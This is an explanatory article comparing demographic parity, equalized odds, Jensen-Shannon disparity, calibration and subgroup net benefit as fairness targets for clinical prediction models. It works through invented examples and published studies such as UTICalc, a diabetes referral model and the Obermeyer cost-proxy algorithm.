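# Choosing between demographic parity, equalized odds and Jensen-Shannon disparity as the fairness target for clinical prediction models

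## Risk scores, decision thresholds and three ways to compare groups

A clinical prediction model uses statistics or machine learning to estimate the probability of a health outcome from facts about a patient. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models the probability that an outcome will occur within a set period. QRISK3, for example, estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Clinicians and health systems use these estimates to decide whom to test or treat, and whom to admit to a programme with limited places.

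Researchers have proposed many numerical tests to detect whether a model serves some groups of patients worse than others. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) extracted 63 of them from the literature. Few developers seem to apply them. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a review of 45 high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, found none that had evaluated a fairness metric.

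A team can choose among three candidates for a fairness target, meaning a property the model ought to have. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of every group. Equalized odds requires it to make errors at the same rates in every group. Jensen-Shannon disparity measures how far apart the groups' scores are, so it is a way to measure how far a model departs from either of these fairness principles rather than a principle itself.

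### From a risk score to a decision

A patient's risk score is the probability that a model estimates for that patient. A decision threshold is the score at or above which the patient gets a test, a treatment or a place. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example called UTICalc, which estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. Children this young cannot produce a urine sample on demand, and getting one quickly requires an uncomfortable catheter. The first version of UTICalc combined five facts (age, sex and circumcision, race, height of fever, and whether the fever had another source) and recommended a catheter at a risk of 2% or more. A second model then added the urine results and recommended antibiotics at 5% or more.

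At the 2% threshold, the first model flagged about 95% of the children who had an infection and about 65% of those who did not. Roughly 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have such an infection. At those rates, doctors would catheterize about 670 of every 1,000 children to find 66 or 67 of the 70 infections. A threshold this low makes sense only if a missed infection is much worse than an unnecessary catheter, which is a clinical judgement that can't be derived from a fairness measure.

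The terms for describing such a model are all defined using simple counts. The table below shows an invented model that gives each of 1,000 patients one of three scores.

| Risk score | Patients | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 750 | 30 | 720 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 10%. The model is also well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. Of the 200 patients who scored 20%, 40 have the outcome, and the other two rows match in the same way.

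At a decision threshold of 20%, the model flags the 250 patients in the 20% and 60% rows, a selection rate of 25%. The two-by-two table of decisions and outcomes contains 70 true positives (flagged, with the outcome), 180 false positives (flagged, without it), 30 false negatives (not flagged, with it) and 720 true negatives (not flagged, without it). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false negative rate is the remaining 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. Medical papers usually call the TPR sensitivity, and one minus the FPR specificity. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 70 of 250, or 28%.

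If the clinic moves the threshold to 60%, the selection rate falls to 5%, the TPR to 30% and the FPR to about 2%, while the PPV rises to 60%. Calibration does not change, because it does not involve a threshold.

### Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity

Write A for a patient's group, Y for the outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not), S for the risk score and D for the decision, which is 1 when S reaches the threshold. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, means equal selection rates in all groups, whatever their outcomes:

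P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b.

Computer scientists were using the idea by 2009. Its best-known formal statement is in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which rejects it as a general account of fairness. The paper defines statistical parity "up to bias ε" as a limit on the distance between two groups' distributions of outcomes, where an outcome is whatever the classifier assigns to a person. For a yes-or-no decision, that distance is the difference between the two selection rates. Dwork and colleagues then gave examples that satisfy parity but are plainly unfair to individuals. In one, an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a group, at the required rate, so that their later failure can justify excluding the group. They proposed individual fairness instead, the rule that people who are similar for the task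 at hand should receive similar treatment. This rule needs an agreed measure of similarity between people, which medicine mostly lacks, and only two of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues collected measure individual fairness.

Equalized odds came five years later, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had two complaints about demographic parity. It lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the base rates differ: a flawless test for a disease that affects 10% of one group and 20% of another would flag 10% and 20%, and so would fail. Their alternative allows the decision to depend on the group only through the true outcome:

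P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 1 and for y = 0.

This means the groups have equal TPRs (the y = 1 case) and equal FPRs (the y = 0 case). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the y = 1 case. For UTICalc, it would mean that children with an infection are equally likely to get the catheter whatever their race.

Equal opportunity has to be reinterpreted for medicine. Hardt and his co-authors worked with credit scores, where Y = 1 stood for a desirable outcome, such as repaying the loan. In a clinical model, Y = 1 usually means that the patient is ill. The formula still fits, because ill patients are the ones who should get the test or treatment, but it protects only them. Equalized odds also gives some protection to patients without the disease, who could be given an unnecessary catheter.

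Suppose a second invented group also has 1,000 patients, with a base rate of 20%, and that the model has the same TPR of 70% and FPR of 20% at the same threshold. It then flags 140 of the 200 patients with the outcome and 160 of the 800 without it, or 300 in all. Equalized odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails because the selection rates are 25% in the first group and 30% in the second. Making these rates equal would require removing flags in the second group or adding them in the first.

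Health researchers lean towards equalized odds mainly because base rates often differ between groups in medicine. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, report that health studies seldom use demographic parity, and illustrate the problem with multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women than in men. Markus (2025) chose equalized odds for the same reason when comparing models between the sexes. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, give another argument, based on benefit to patients. They assume that each false positive and each false negative does a fixed amount of harm and that nothing else affects benefit. Under that assumption, equalized odds gives patients with the outcome the same expected benefit in every group, and does the same for patients without it. They admit that the assumption oversimplifies clinical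 decisions because it ignores limited capacity and possible bias in the recorded outcomes, which are the usual starting points of the case for demographic parity.

### Two choices behind three names

Jensen-Shannon disparity comes from information theory and does not include a standard for who deserves what. It compares the distribution of risk scores in each of two groups with the average of the two distributions. The mean of the two distances from that average is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Amazon's Clarify software includes the divergence among its bias metrics and applies it to the distribution of labels in a dataset. Amazon describes it as a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure that can change when the two distributions swap places. For risk scores, the divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that a patient's score gives about which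 group the patient came from, when the patient is picked at random with an even chance of either group. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when the score always reveals the group.

A divergence of 0 therefore means that the score is independent of the group, so demographic parity holds at every threshold. If an analyst calculates the divergence separately for patients with and without the outcome and gets 0 both times, the score is independent of the group once the outcome is known, so equalized odds holds at every threshold.

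Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, set this out in general form. Their measure of departure from demographic parity adds up, over the groups, the distance between the group's score distribution and that of the whole population:

M(demographic parity) = Σₐ dist[ P(S | A = a), P(S) ]

Their measure for equalized odds makes the same comparison within each outcome and adds the results:

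M(equalized odds) = Σ_y Σₐ dist[ P(S | A = a, Y = y), P(S | Y = y) ]

"Dist" can be any reasonable distance. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far scores would have to move to make two distributions match. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, once to compare whole groups and once to compare only patients about whom the surgeon had made the same decision. Changing the distance changes the size of the number and what it is sensitive to, but not the underlying principle.

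Choosing among demographic parity, equalized odds and Jensen-Shannon disparity involves two separate choices. The first is whether the score must be independent of group across all patients or among patients with the same outcome. The second is whether to measure departures from independence at one decision threshold or over the whole distribution of scores.

| What must not depend on the group | Measured at one decision threshold | Measured over the whole score distribution |
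|---|---|---|
| The score | Demographic parity: gap in selection rates | Jensen-Shannon disparity between whole groups |
| The score among patients with the same outcome | Equalized odds: gaps in TPR and FPR (equal opportunity: TPR only) | Jensen-Shannon disparity calculated separately for patients with and without the outcome |

Matos and colleagues classify metrics in a similar way, by whether they use the recorded outcome and whether they use a threshold. Of the 61 group metrics they collected, 26 use both, 22 use only the outcome, 7 use only a threshold, and 6 use neither. Most of these metrics use the outcome, though their categories are broader than the rows of the grid because "uses the outcome" also includes comparisons of calibration and overall accuracy.

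The two columns are not equivalent. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls independence of the whole score "strong" demographic parity and independence of the decision "weak", and notes that the strong form implies the weak one but not the reverse. Suppose the invented model is applied to another group of 1,000, in which 100 patients score 20% and 150 score 60%. At a threshold of 20%, it flags 250 patients, as in the first group, so weak demographic parity holds. At 60%, however, it flags 15% of this group and 5% of the first.

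The same relation holds in the lower row and can be expressed with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from high to low. Hardt and colleagues showed that a score satisfies equalized odds at every threshold only if each threshold puts every group at the same point on the ROC plot. A score can fail this condition even when the groups' curves coincide, because a threshold of 20% may correspond to one point on the curve for women and another for men.

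Which column a team needs depends on how staff will use the score. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) points out that a continuous score can produce an unlimited number of yes-or-no rules, one for each threshold. If a hospital ranks patients by score and works down the list as far as resources allow, no single threshold describes its decisions. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* gives this reason for relying on threshold-free measures. UTICalc's catheter decision, by contrast, uses a single threshold of 2%. A difference between groups in how many children score 40% rather than 60% doesn't affect anyone's care, but it would still add to the Jensen-Shannon disparity. As a middle course, Markus compared TPRs and FPRs across a range of thresholds.

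Choosing between the rows is a moral decision that statistics cannot settle. Someone who chooses the upper row believes that group differences in recorded outcomes should not lead to differences in who gets flagged, while someone who chooses the lower row accepts the recorded outcome as a fair basis for treating patients differently.

### Calibration within groups, the rival criterion

Many critics of these targets would rather have a criterion that appears nowhere in the grid. Calibration within groups requires that a score mean the same thing, and the right thing, for everyone:

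P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a.

Equalized odds compares scores across groups among patients with the same outcome. Calibration requires that, in every group, the outcome frequency at each score match the score itself. A looser version, which statisticians call sufficiency, requires only that the outcome frequency at each score be equal across groups. A model that overstated everyone's risk by the same amount would satisfy sufficiency but not calibration.

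Calibration within groups appeals to clinicians because they want a score of 20% to mean a one-in-five risk for the patient they are treating. A treatment threshold loses its justification if 20% means one in ten for one group and one in three for another. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* adds that when the person deciding can see both the score and the patient's group, poor calibration in one group gives them a reason to read identical scores differently.

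Matos and colleagues are closer to this view. They rate equalized odds "inadvisable" as a metric because combining TPR and FPR into one figure makes it hard to interpret, though they accept the gaps in TPR and FPR as relevant when a study reports both. They call equal calibration across groups desirable in principle, but they find that the literature defines it vaguely and advise caution with the existing metrics.

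A team usually cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once. In the example where both groups had a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%, the PPV was 28% in the first group and 47% in the second, so a flag implied a different probability of the outcome in each. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group will not, in general, satisfy equalized odds.

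### The order of the work

A team cannot choose a target from the definitions alone, and if it starts by calculating metrics, it may end up defending whichever target its model happens to meet. It is safer to start by establishing what a flag leads to, who benefits from one, and whether places are limited. The team can then examine the outcome data, because the measures in the lower row of the grid are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes, and a difference in base rates can reflect real differences in disease or unequal access to diagnosis. Next, it can calculate the measures on its own model and work out what each target would force it to change, given those base rates. It is ready to choose a target only after these steps, whether for a diagnostic or treatment threshold or for allocating scarce care. It then has to build the target into the model, measure what patients in each group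 lose as a result, record its reasons, and keep checking the model once clinicians are using it.

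## Stating the decision that the score will guide

Before it calculates any fairness measure, a team should write down who will act on the score, what a flagged patient receives, whether that is in short supply, and what harm each kind of error does. One model can need several such statements. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) built a model of five-year risk of type 2 diabetes, which clinicians would use to refer people to a diet and exercise programme. The table compares this referral decision with UTICalc's catheter decision and with a hypothetical version of the referral in which the programme has only 500 places.

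| | Catheter for a feverish child | Referral to a diabetes programme | The same programme with 500 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Emergency doctor | Clinician, with the patient | Programme manager |
| What a flagged patient receives | A urine test by catheter | Help with diet and exercise | Help with diet and exercise |
| Limit on places | None | None | 500 |
| Cost of a false negative | An untreated infection | A lost chance to prevent diabetes | A lost chance to prevent diabetes |
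| Cost of a false positive | An uncomfortable, needless procedure | Wasted time and effort | Wasted time and effort, and a place that someone else loses |

The decisions in the last two columns could use the same scores from the same model. They still pose different moral problems, because places are limited only in the last column, where giving a place to one patient means denying it to another.

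### Shared aims and competing claims

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, base their account of fairness on this difference. They call a prediction "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the person being scored. A loan applicant, for example, wants a high credit rating whether or not it is accurate. Most clinical predictions are not polar, because the patient and the clinician both want an accurate score. A patient deciding whether to take a statin gains nothing from a risk score that is too low or too high, and one that is too high could lead to years of unnecessary treatment.

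Clinical predictions become polar when a health system uses them to ration something that all the candidates could benefit from, such as a donor organ, an intensive care bed or a place on a disease management programme. Every candidate then wants a high score. Predictions are also polar when a score can trigger something coercive, such as involuntary commitment or a child abuse investigation, because everyone then wants a low score.

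Paulus and Kent argue that questions of fairness arise only for polar predictions. They rely on a philosophical account in which people appeal to justice to settle conflicting claims, and to other values when they share a purpose. A more accurate model cannot settle conflicting claims. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model puts 800 people above the diabetes threshold for the 500 places. Given the same correct predictions, the manager could take the 500 at highest risk, take the 500 who would benefit most from the programme, give priority to people whom the health system has served badly, or hold a lottery.

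Accuracy matters for both kinds of decision. Paulus and Kent use "bias" for faults in the data or the model that make it perform worse in some groups. These include label bias, where the recorded outcome misstates the true one more in one group than in another. Paulus and Kent think removing bias is enough for non-polar decisions, but that for polar decisions a team must also choose a fairness criterion, such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Their view conflicts with the usual advice to use equalized odds for diagnosis, because when patient and doctor share an aim, it requires accurate risks in every group but not equal TPRs.

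The distinction also affects whether a model should use race as a predictor. When race predicts an outcome in ways the other variables miss, Paulus and Kent would include it for non-polar decisions, since leaving it out makes predictions worse for everyone and often worst for minorities. They compare using race for rationing to using it in lending, which they consider unethical even if it makes the lender's decisions more efficient.

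They call their framework provisional. The polarity of a prediction is not always obvious, and one equation can serve both purposes. For example, doctors use estimates of kidney function both to set drug doses and to manage transplant lists. A budget can also make a decision polar, even if nobody announces a limit on places. If a payer raises the threshold for the diabetes programme from 15% to 25% to save money, people with risks in between lose a place that would have benefited them. The team therefore needs to know how its threshold was chosen.

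### How harms and benefits set the threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the outcome, and H the harm of treating one who does not. For a patient whose risk is p, treatment has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, and the decision threshold t is the risk at which the two are equal:

tB = (1 − t)H, so H/B = t/(1 − t)

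Every threshold therefore implies a ratio of harm to benefit, which is 1 to 9 at a threshold of 10%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, and who therefore regards missing such a cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. UTICalc's 2% threshold for a catheter implies a ratio of 1 to 49, and its 5% threshold for antibiotics implies 1 to 19. Someone who thinks 49 needless catheters are too many for one infection has reason to argue for a higher threshold.

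Reasonable people can want different thresholds. In Vickers and colleagues' example, a man with school-age children may want a biopsy at a low risk, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait, though Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20%. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients, and this is as bad as the heart attack the drug is meant to prevent. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only for patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. When a treatment is less effective or more harmful in one group, a single threshold is wrong for at least one of the groups, and equal error rates at that threshold do not correct this.

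Net benefit uses the same ratio to put both kinds of error on one scale. For N patients it is:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Vickers and colleagues describe a test for men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, of whom 10% have a high-grade cancer. The test has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 10%. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 of the 100 cancers and flags 90 of the 900 men without one. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is:

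40/1,000 − (90/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.03

This is equivalent to finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A biopsy for every man has a net benefit of 100/1,000 − (900/1,000) × (1/9) = 0, the same as no biopsies, so the test is the best of the three policies. At a threshold of 5%, however, the test has a net benefit of about 0.035, and a biopsy for every man has a net benefit of about 0.053. Men who are that worried about cancer would do better to skip the test and have the biopsy.

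### Net benefit within groups

Ordinary net benefit is a poor way to compare groups. A policy of treating no one has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does more damage where the disease is more common. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore put the base rate, π, back into the formula:

Subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × [TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)]

The weight λ represents how effective the treatment is, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it removes all the harm of the outcome. If nobody in a group receives treatment, the group scores 1 when nobody has the outcome and 0 when everyone has it.

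They tried this on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British research database. They set the referral threshold at 15%, as in clinical use of an existing diabetes score, and λ at 0.58, because one prevention programme had reduced new cases by 58%. The table gives each subgroup's net benefit per 10,000 people if clinicians refer no one and if they use a model that includes ethnicity.

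| Ethnic group | Share of cohort | No one referred | Model including ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94.3% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 1.8% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 1.6% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 2.1% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the Asian group gained the most. The gap between the white and Asian groups shrank by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373. A model that omitted ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian group and gave it 32 fewer units of benefit per 10,000 people than the model that included ethnicity.

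Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tested a policy they called "purely fair", which picked 5% of people at random. It narrowed the gap too, but it left both the white and the Asian groups worse off than if clinicians had referred no one. Random selection gives every group a selection rate, a TPR and an FPR of 5%, apart from chance variation. It therefore satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds while harming patients, so neither criterion is a sufficient test of a good model.

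The gains in the last column are better evidence about the model than the scores, which mostly reflect how common diabetes is in each group. However, by using the same λ for everyone, the calculation assumes that the programme works equally well in all four groups. The method also does not correct for outcomes that doctors record less accurately in some groups. The Asian and Black groups were small, so their estimates are less precise.

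When places are unlimited, a team can improve the benefit in each group without taking anything from the others. If places are capped, however, lowering the threshold for one group requires raising it for another. In their lung cancer screening example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues plotted the best available combinations of benefit to the whole population and benefit to the most deprived fifth, and left the choice between them to decision-makers. A health system can use this kind of plot to quantify the trade-off between Paulus and Kent's competing claims.

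Anderson and colleagues object that net benefit leaves out preferences such as aversion to risk. For UTICalc they instead built a decision tree from the catheter through the urine result and antibiotics to the child's outcome. They valued each path by what an insurer or patient might pay. They then compared the first version of UTICalc with a 2022 version that replaced race with previous urinary infections and the duration of the fever.

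The new version brought the true positive rates of Black and other children closer together. It changed the catheter recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from no to yes, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly from yes to no. Yet average expected utility fell by only 0.0005 from the original version's 0.9504. The difference in utility between the groups shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068. Anderson and colleagues report that this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes.

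That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The difference more than halved in a small sample, and the change is three times its reported standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with such a high p-value. But the study does show that a team can't use a change in the TPR gap to infer how much patients gain.

### The Matos review and its decision tree

Matos and colleagues have published the broadest appraisal of these measures for clinical models. They searched five databases for work from 2014 to October 2024, screened 820 records and found 63 metrics in 42 publications. Researchers had designed only 19 of the 63 for health care. The earlier preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), had 62 metrics from 41 publications. In the published review, they rate metrics as recommended under stated conditions, to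 be used with caution, or inadvisable. These ratings are reasoned judgements, since the reviewers ran no simulations and did not test the metrics on patient data.

Their decision tree for choosing a metric has three questions:

1. Are the patterns in the data, including the recorded outcomes, acceptable as a reference? If so, the team compares the model's performance between groups. If the records may reflect something like unequal access to care, it compares scores or selection rates without using the outcome.
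2. Should the comparison use the probabilities themselves, or the yes-or-no decisions that follow from a threshold?
3. If the team is comparing performance, which aspect matters? For probabilities, it can choose calibration, discrimination (how well the scores separate patients with and without the outcome) or a mixture of the two. For decisions, it can choose particular error rates, a summary such as accuracy, or clinical utility.

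The tree's three questions don't cover whether patients are competing for places, so the tree can't replace a statement of the decision. A team with 500 places to allocate and a team with unlimited places could give the same answers and arrive at the same metric.

The table gives the verdicts that matter most for choosing among the three targets.

| Metric | Verdict | Main reasons or conditions |
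|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (demographic parity) | Use with caution | The selection rate must matter, risk must not differ between groups, and the threshold must be appropriate |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended under conditions | The legitimate factor must not be expected to interact with group membership |
| Gaps in TPR and FPR, reported together | Use with caution | Easy to interpret, but thresholds are often arbitrary |
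| Equalized odds as one metric | Inadvisable | No clear way to combine the two rates |
| Earth mover's distance within each outcome | Use with caution | Relevant in principle, but hard to interpret and little tested |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended under conditions | There must be a clear rationale in terms of clinical utility |

### Testing the verdicts

The conditions on statistical parity are hard to apply. A team following the decision tree reaches this metric when it doubts the recorded outcomes, but the metric is appropriate only if true risk is the same in every group, and the team cannot establish that from outcomes it doubts. It needs outside evidence, such as a survey that tested everyone for the disease. If that evidence shows equal risk, a gap in selection rates is a useful warning of a problem with the data or the model. If it shows unequal risk, equalizing selection rates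 would mean flagging some patients who are at lower risk than others who go unflagged.

Conditional statistical parity deals with some of this by comparing only patients who share a legitimate factor L, such as the same existing illnesses:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = b)

Matos and colleagues like that it fits European Union non-discrimination law, and they suggest using it as a check even where outcomes are reliable. In prostate biopsy, for instance, known risk factors should explain any difference in selection rates between groups. If they do not, the team may have overlooked a risk factor or used an unrepresentative sample.

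The preprint also included the condition that no true differences between the groups remain after accounting for the legitimate factors. The published version drops this condition, but it is worth keeping. Without it, the metric would require equal selection rates even for two groups that could have the same illnesses but different risks. Someone must also decide which factors count as legitimate, and Paulus and Kent point out that this is itself a question of fairness.

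Matos and colleagues judge equalized odds more harshly than any other metric in the table, mainly for merging two rates into one number, and they are right to object to that. Suppose a model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in one group, and a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20% in another. The model does worse on both rates in the second group. Yet the average odds difference, a common summary that averages the two gaps with their signs, is (10 − 10)/2 = 0. Ignoring the signs would give 10 points, but would hide whether the problem was missed disease or needless treatment.

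This objection is not a reason to avoid requiring both rates to be equal, because a team can check the two conditions separately and report two gaps. Matos and colleagues also note that equalized odds is incompatible with predictive parity (equal PPVs) when base rates differ. But that conflict is equally a problem for predictive parity, which they rate "use with caution", so it can't justify rating equalized odds more harshly.

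Two other arguments do weaken equalized odds as a target. The first comes from *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which assesses 32 performance measures. It calls a measure "proper" if its expected value is best when a model gives the correct probabilities. No measure based on classifications is proper at clinically relevant thresholds, except when the threshold is 50% or equals the base rate. The TPR, for example, is not proper because a model can reach 100% by giving everyone a high score. A team that must equalize TPRs could therefore do so by overstating risk in one group, and the threshold would then no longer reflect the harms and benefits that justified it.

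The other argument applies to any target that demands equality, including demographic parity. A team can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which critics call levelling down. Matos and colleagues would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group, though they give no figure for it. They concede that a gap can matter even when every group benefits, because the group that gains least may be the first to lose out as a model deteriorates. A team can both set a minimum standard and report the remaining gaps.

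The review does not name a Jensen-Shannon metric. The closest metric it names is the earth mover's distance between groups' scores, calculated separately for patients with and without the outcome. The review cites a cardiovascular model in which changing the training method reduced this distance between men and women with the outcome from 0.0167 to 0.0059. In terms of predicted risk, the average shift fell from about 1.7 percentage points to 0.6. Jensen-Shannon disparity is measured in bits, which have no such clinical meaning, so the warning about interpretation applies more strongly to it. Neither number shows whether the shift moves anyone across a decision threshold.

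The reviewers are less consistent about evidence. They do not recommend the earth mover's distance, partly because it has not been evaluated enough, but they do recommend subgroup net benefit, which they say also needs further evaluation. Their better reason for preferring it is that it measures consequences for patients. In the preprint, they recommended it only where the benefit lies mainly in true negatives, whereas the published version requires a clear rationale in terms of clinical utility. A team can meet that condition only after working out its threshold and the effect of treatment.

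### Questions to answer before calculating a metric

- Who will act on the score, and can they overrule it?
- What does a flagged patient receive, and would patients below the threshold benefit from it too?
- Is there a limit on places, or a budget that has influenced the threshold?
- How many false positives are worth one true positive, and does the threshold match that answer?
- Do the benefits or harms of treatment differ between groups?
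- Does the recorded outcome measure the need that the care is meant to meet, and is it equally reliable in every group?
- What is the least benefit that the team would accept for any group?

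## Finding out why outcome rates differ between groups

Once a team has stated the decision, it should compare the recorded base rates of its patient groups and find out why they differ. The disease may really be more common in one group, sometimes because of poverty or poor access to care. The recorded outcome may be a proxy that understates illness more in one group than in another. Doctors may have tested one group less often. The patients in the dataset may also differ from those the model will serve.

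Any of these causes can produce the same gap in the records, and several can operate at once. They affect the candidate fairness measures differently.

| Source of the difference | Sign in the data | What would confirm it | Effect on selection rates and whole-group Jensen-Shannon disparity | Effect on TPR, FPR and Jensen-Shannon disparity within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference in disease | The gap remains in measurements that don't depend on access to care | A survey that tests everyone | Groups differ even if the model is accurate | Groups usually differ even if the model is accurate |
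| Label bias from a proxy | At the same score, one group is sicker | A more direct measure of illness | The scores carry the label's error, which can hide or reverse a gap | The measures describe errors about the proxy, not about illness |
| Unequal testing | Patients at similar risk get fewer tests in one group | Tests on a random sample of untested patients | Scores may be too low in the undertested group | Undiagnosed patients count as healthy |
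| Selection into the data | Patients in the dataset differ by group in severity or earlier care | Follow-up of everyone eligible, including those left out | The figures may not hold outside the dataset | The figures may not hold outside the dataset |

### True differences in disease

Diabetes in the United States is a fairly clear case of a true difference. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, modelled diabetes risk in 18,000 people from a national health survey. Coots, Linn and colleagues explain in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that the survey's outcome probably captures true disease, because it combines a blood test with people's reports of a diagnosis. Reported diagnoses alone would miss more cases in groups that see doctors less.

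The model used age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. At the 1.5% threshold for screening, it flagged 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. It missed 1.7% of the white patients who had diabetes and less than 0.1% of the Asian patients who did. The model therefore failed both demographic parity and equalized odds, even though its estimates matched the observed rates in each group.

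Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that such gaps are normal even when the data represent the population well. They analysed an ideal model, which gives the true probability of the outcome for any set of predictors. They considered several ways in which groups can differ:

- **Covariate shift:** one group is older, for example, but patients with the same predictors have the same risk.
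- **Outcome shift:** the groups have the same predictors, but an unmeasured cause gives them different risks.
- **Label shift:** the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it.
- **Presentation shift:** the disease is equally common but looks different, as heart attacks can in women and men.

The ideal model is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only under label shift, and only if it does not use group membership. An ideal model that uses group membership is calibrated in every group under all four kinds of shift. A gap in true positive rate between groups is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad.

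For example, the invented model from the first section gave scores of 4%, 20% and 60% to 750, 200 and 50 patients. At a threshold of 20%, it had a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%. Suppose a second group has 500, 350 and 150 patients at those scores, and the scores are just as accurate. The TPR is then 160 of 180, or 89%, and the FPR is 340 of 820, or 41%. The gaps in TPR and FPR arise only because more of the second group is at high risk.

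To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population until it matches a subgroup on some variable, then compare performance again. When the invented population is reweighted so that 50%, 35% and 15% of patients have the three scores, its TPR and FPR also become 89% and 41%, so the mix of scores explains the entire gap.

The method's main limitation is that it assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate. A badly fitted model can also go undetected when the team reweights by score, and reweighting by predictors cannot distinguish poor fit in a small group from a real difference between groups. The tests on real data used census records of income and public health insurance, not clinical outcomes.

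### A cost label that understated illness

Label bias can arise when a team cannot observe the outcome it cares about and predicts a proxy instead. Predictions can then be systematically wrong for some groups if the proxy's error is correlated with the predictors (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*).

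The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The health system in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

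Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with later costs and health records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost but not for illness. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score.

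The algorithm failed in this way because spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes may include barriers to care such as transport and work, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. The gap was hard to see in average recorded costs, which were 12% higher for Black patients than for white patients, because Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions.

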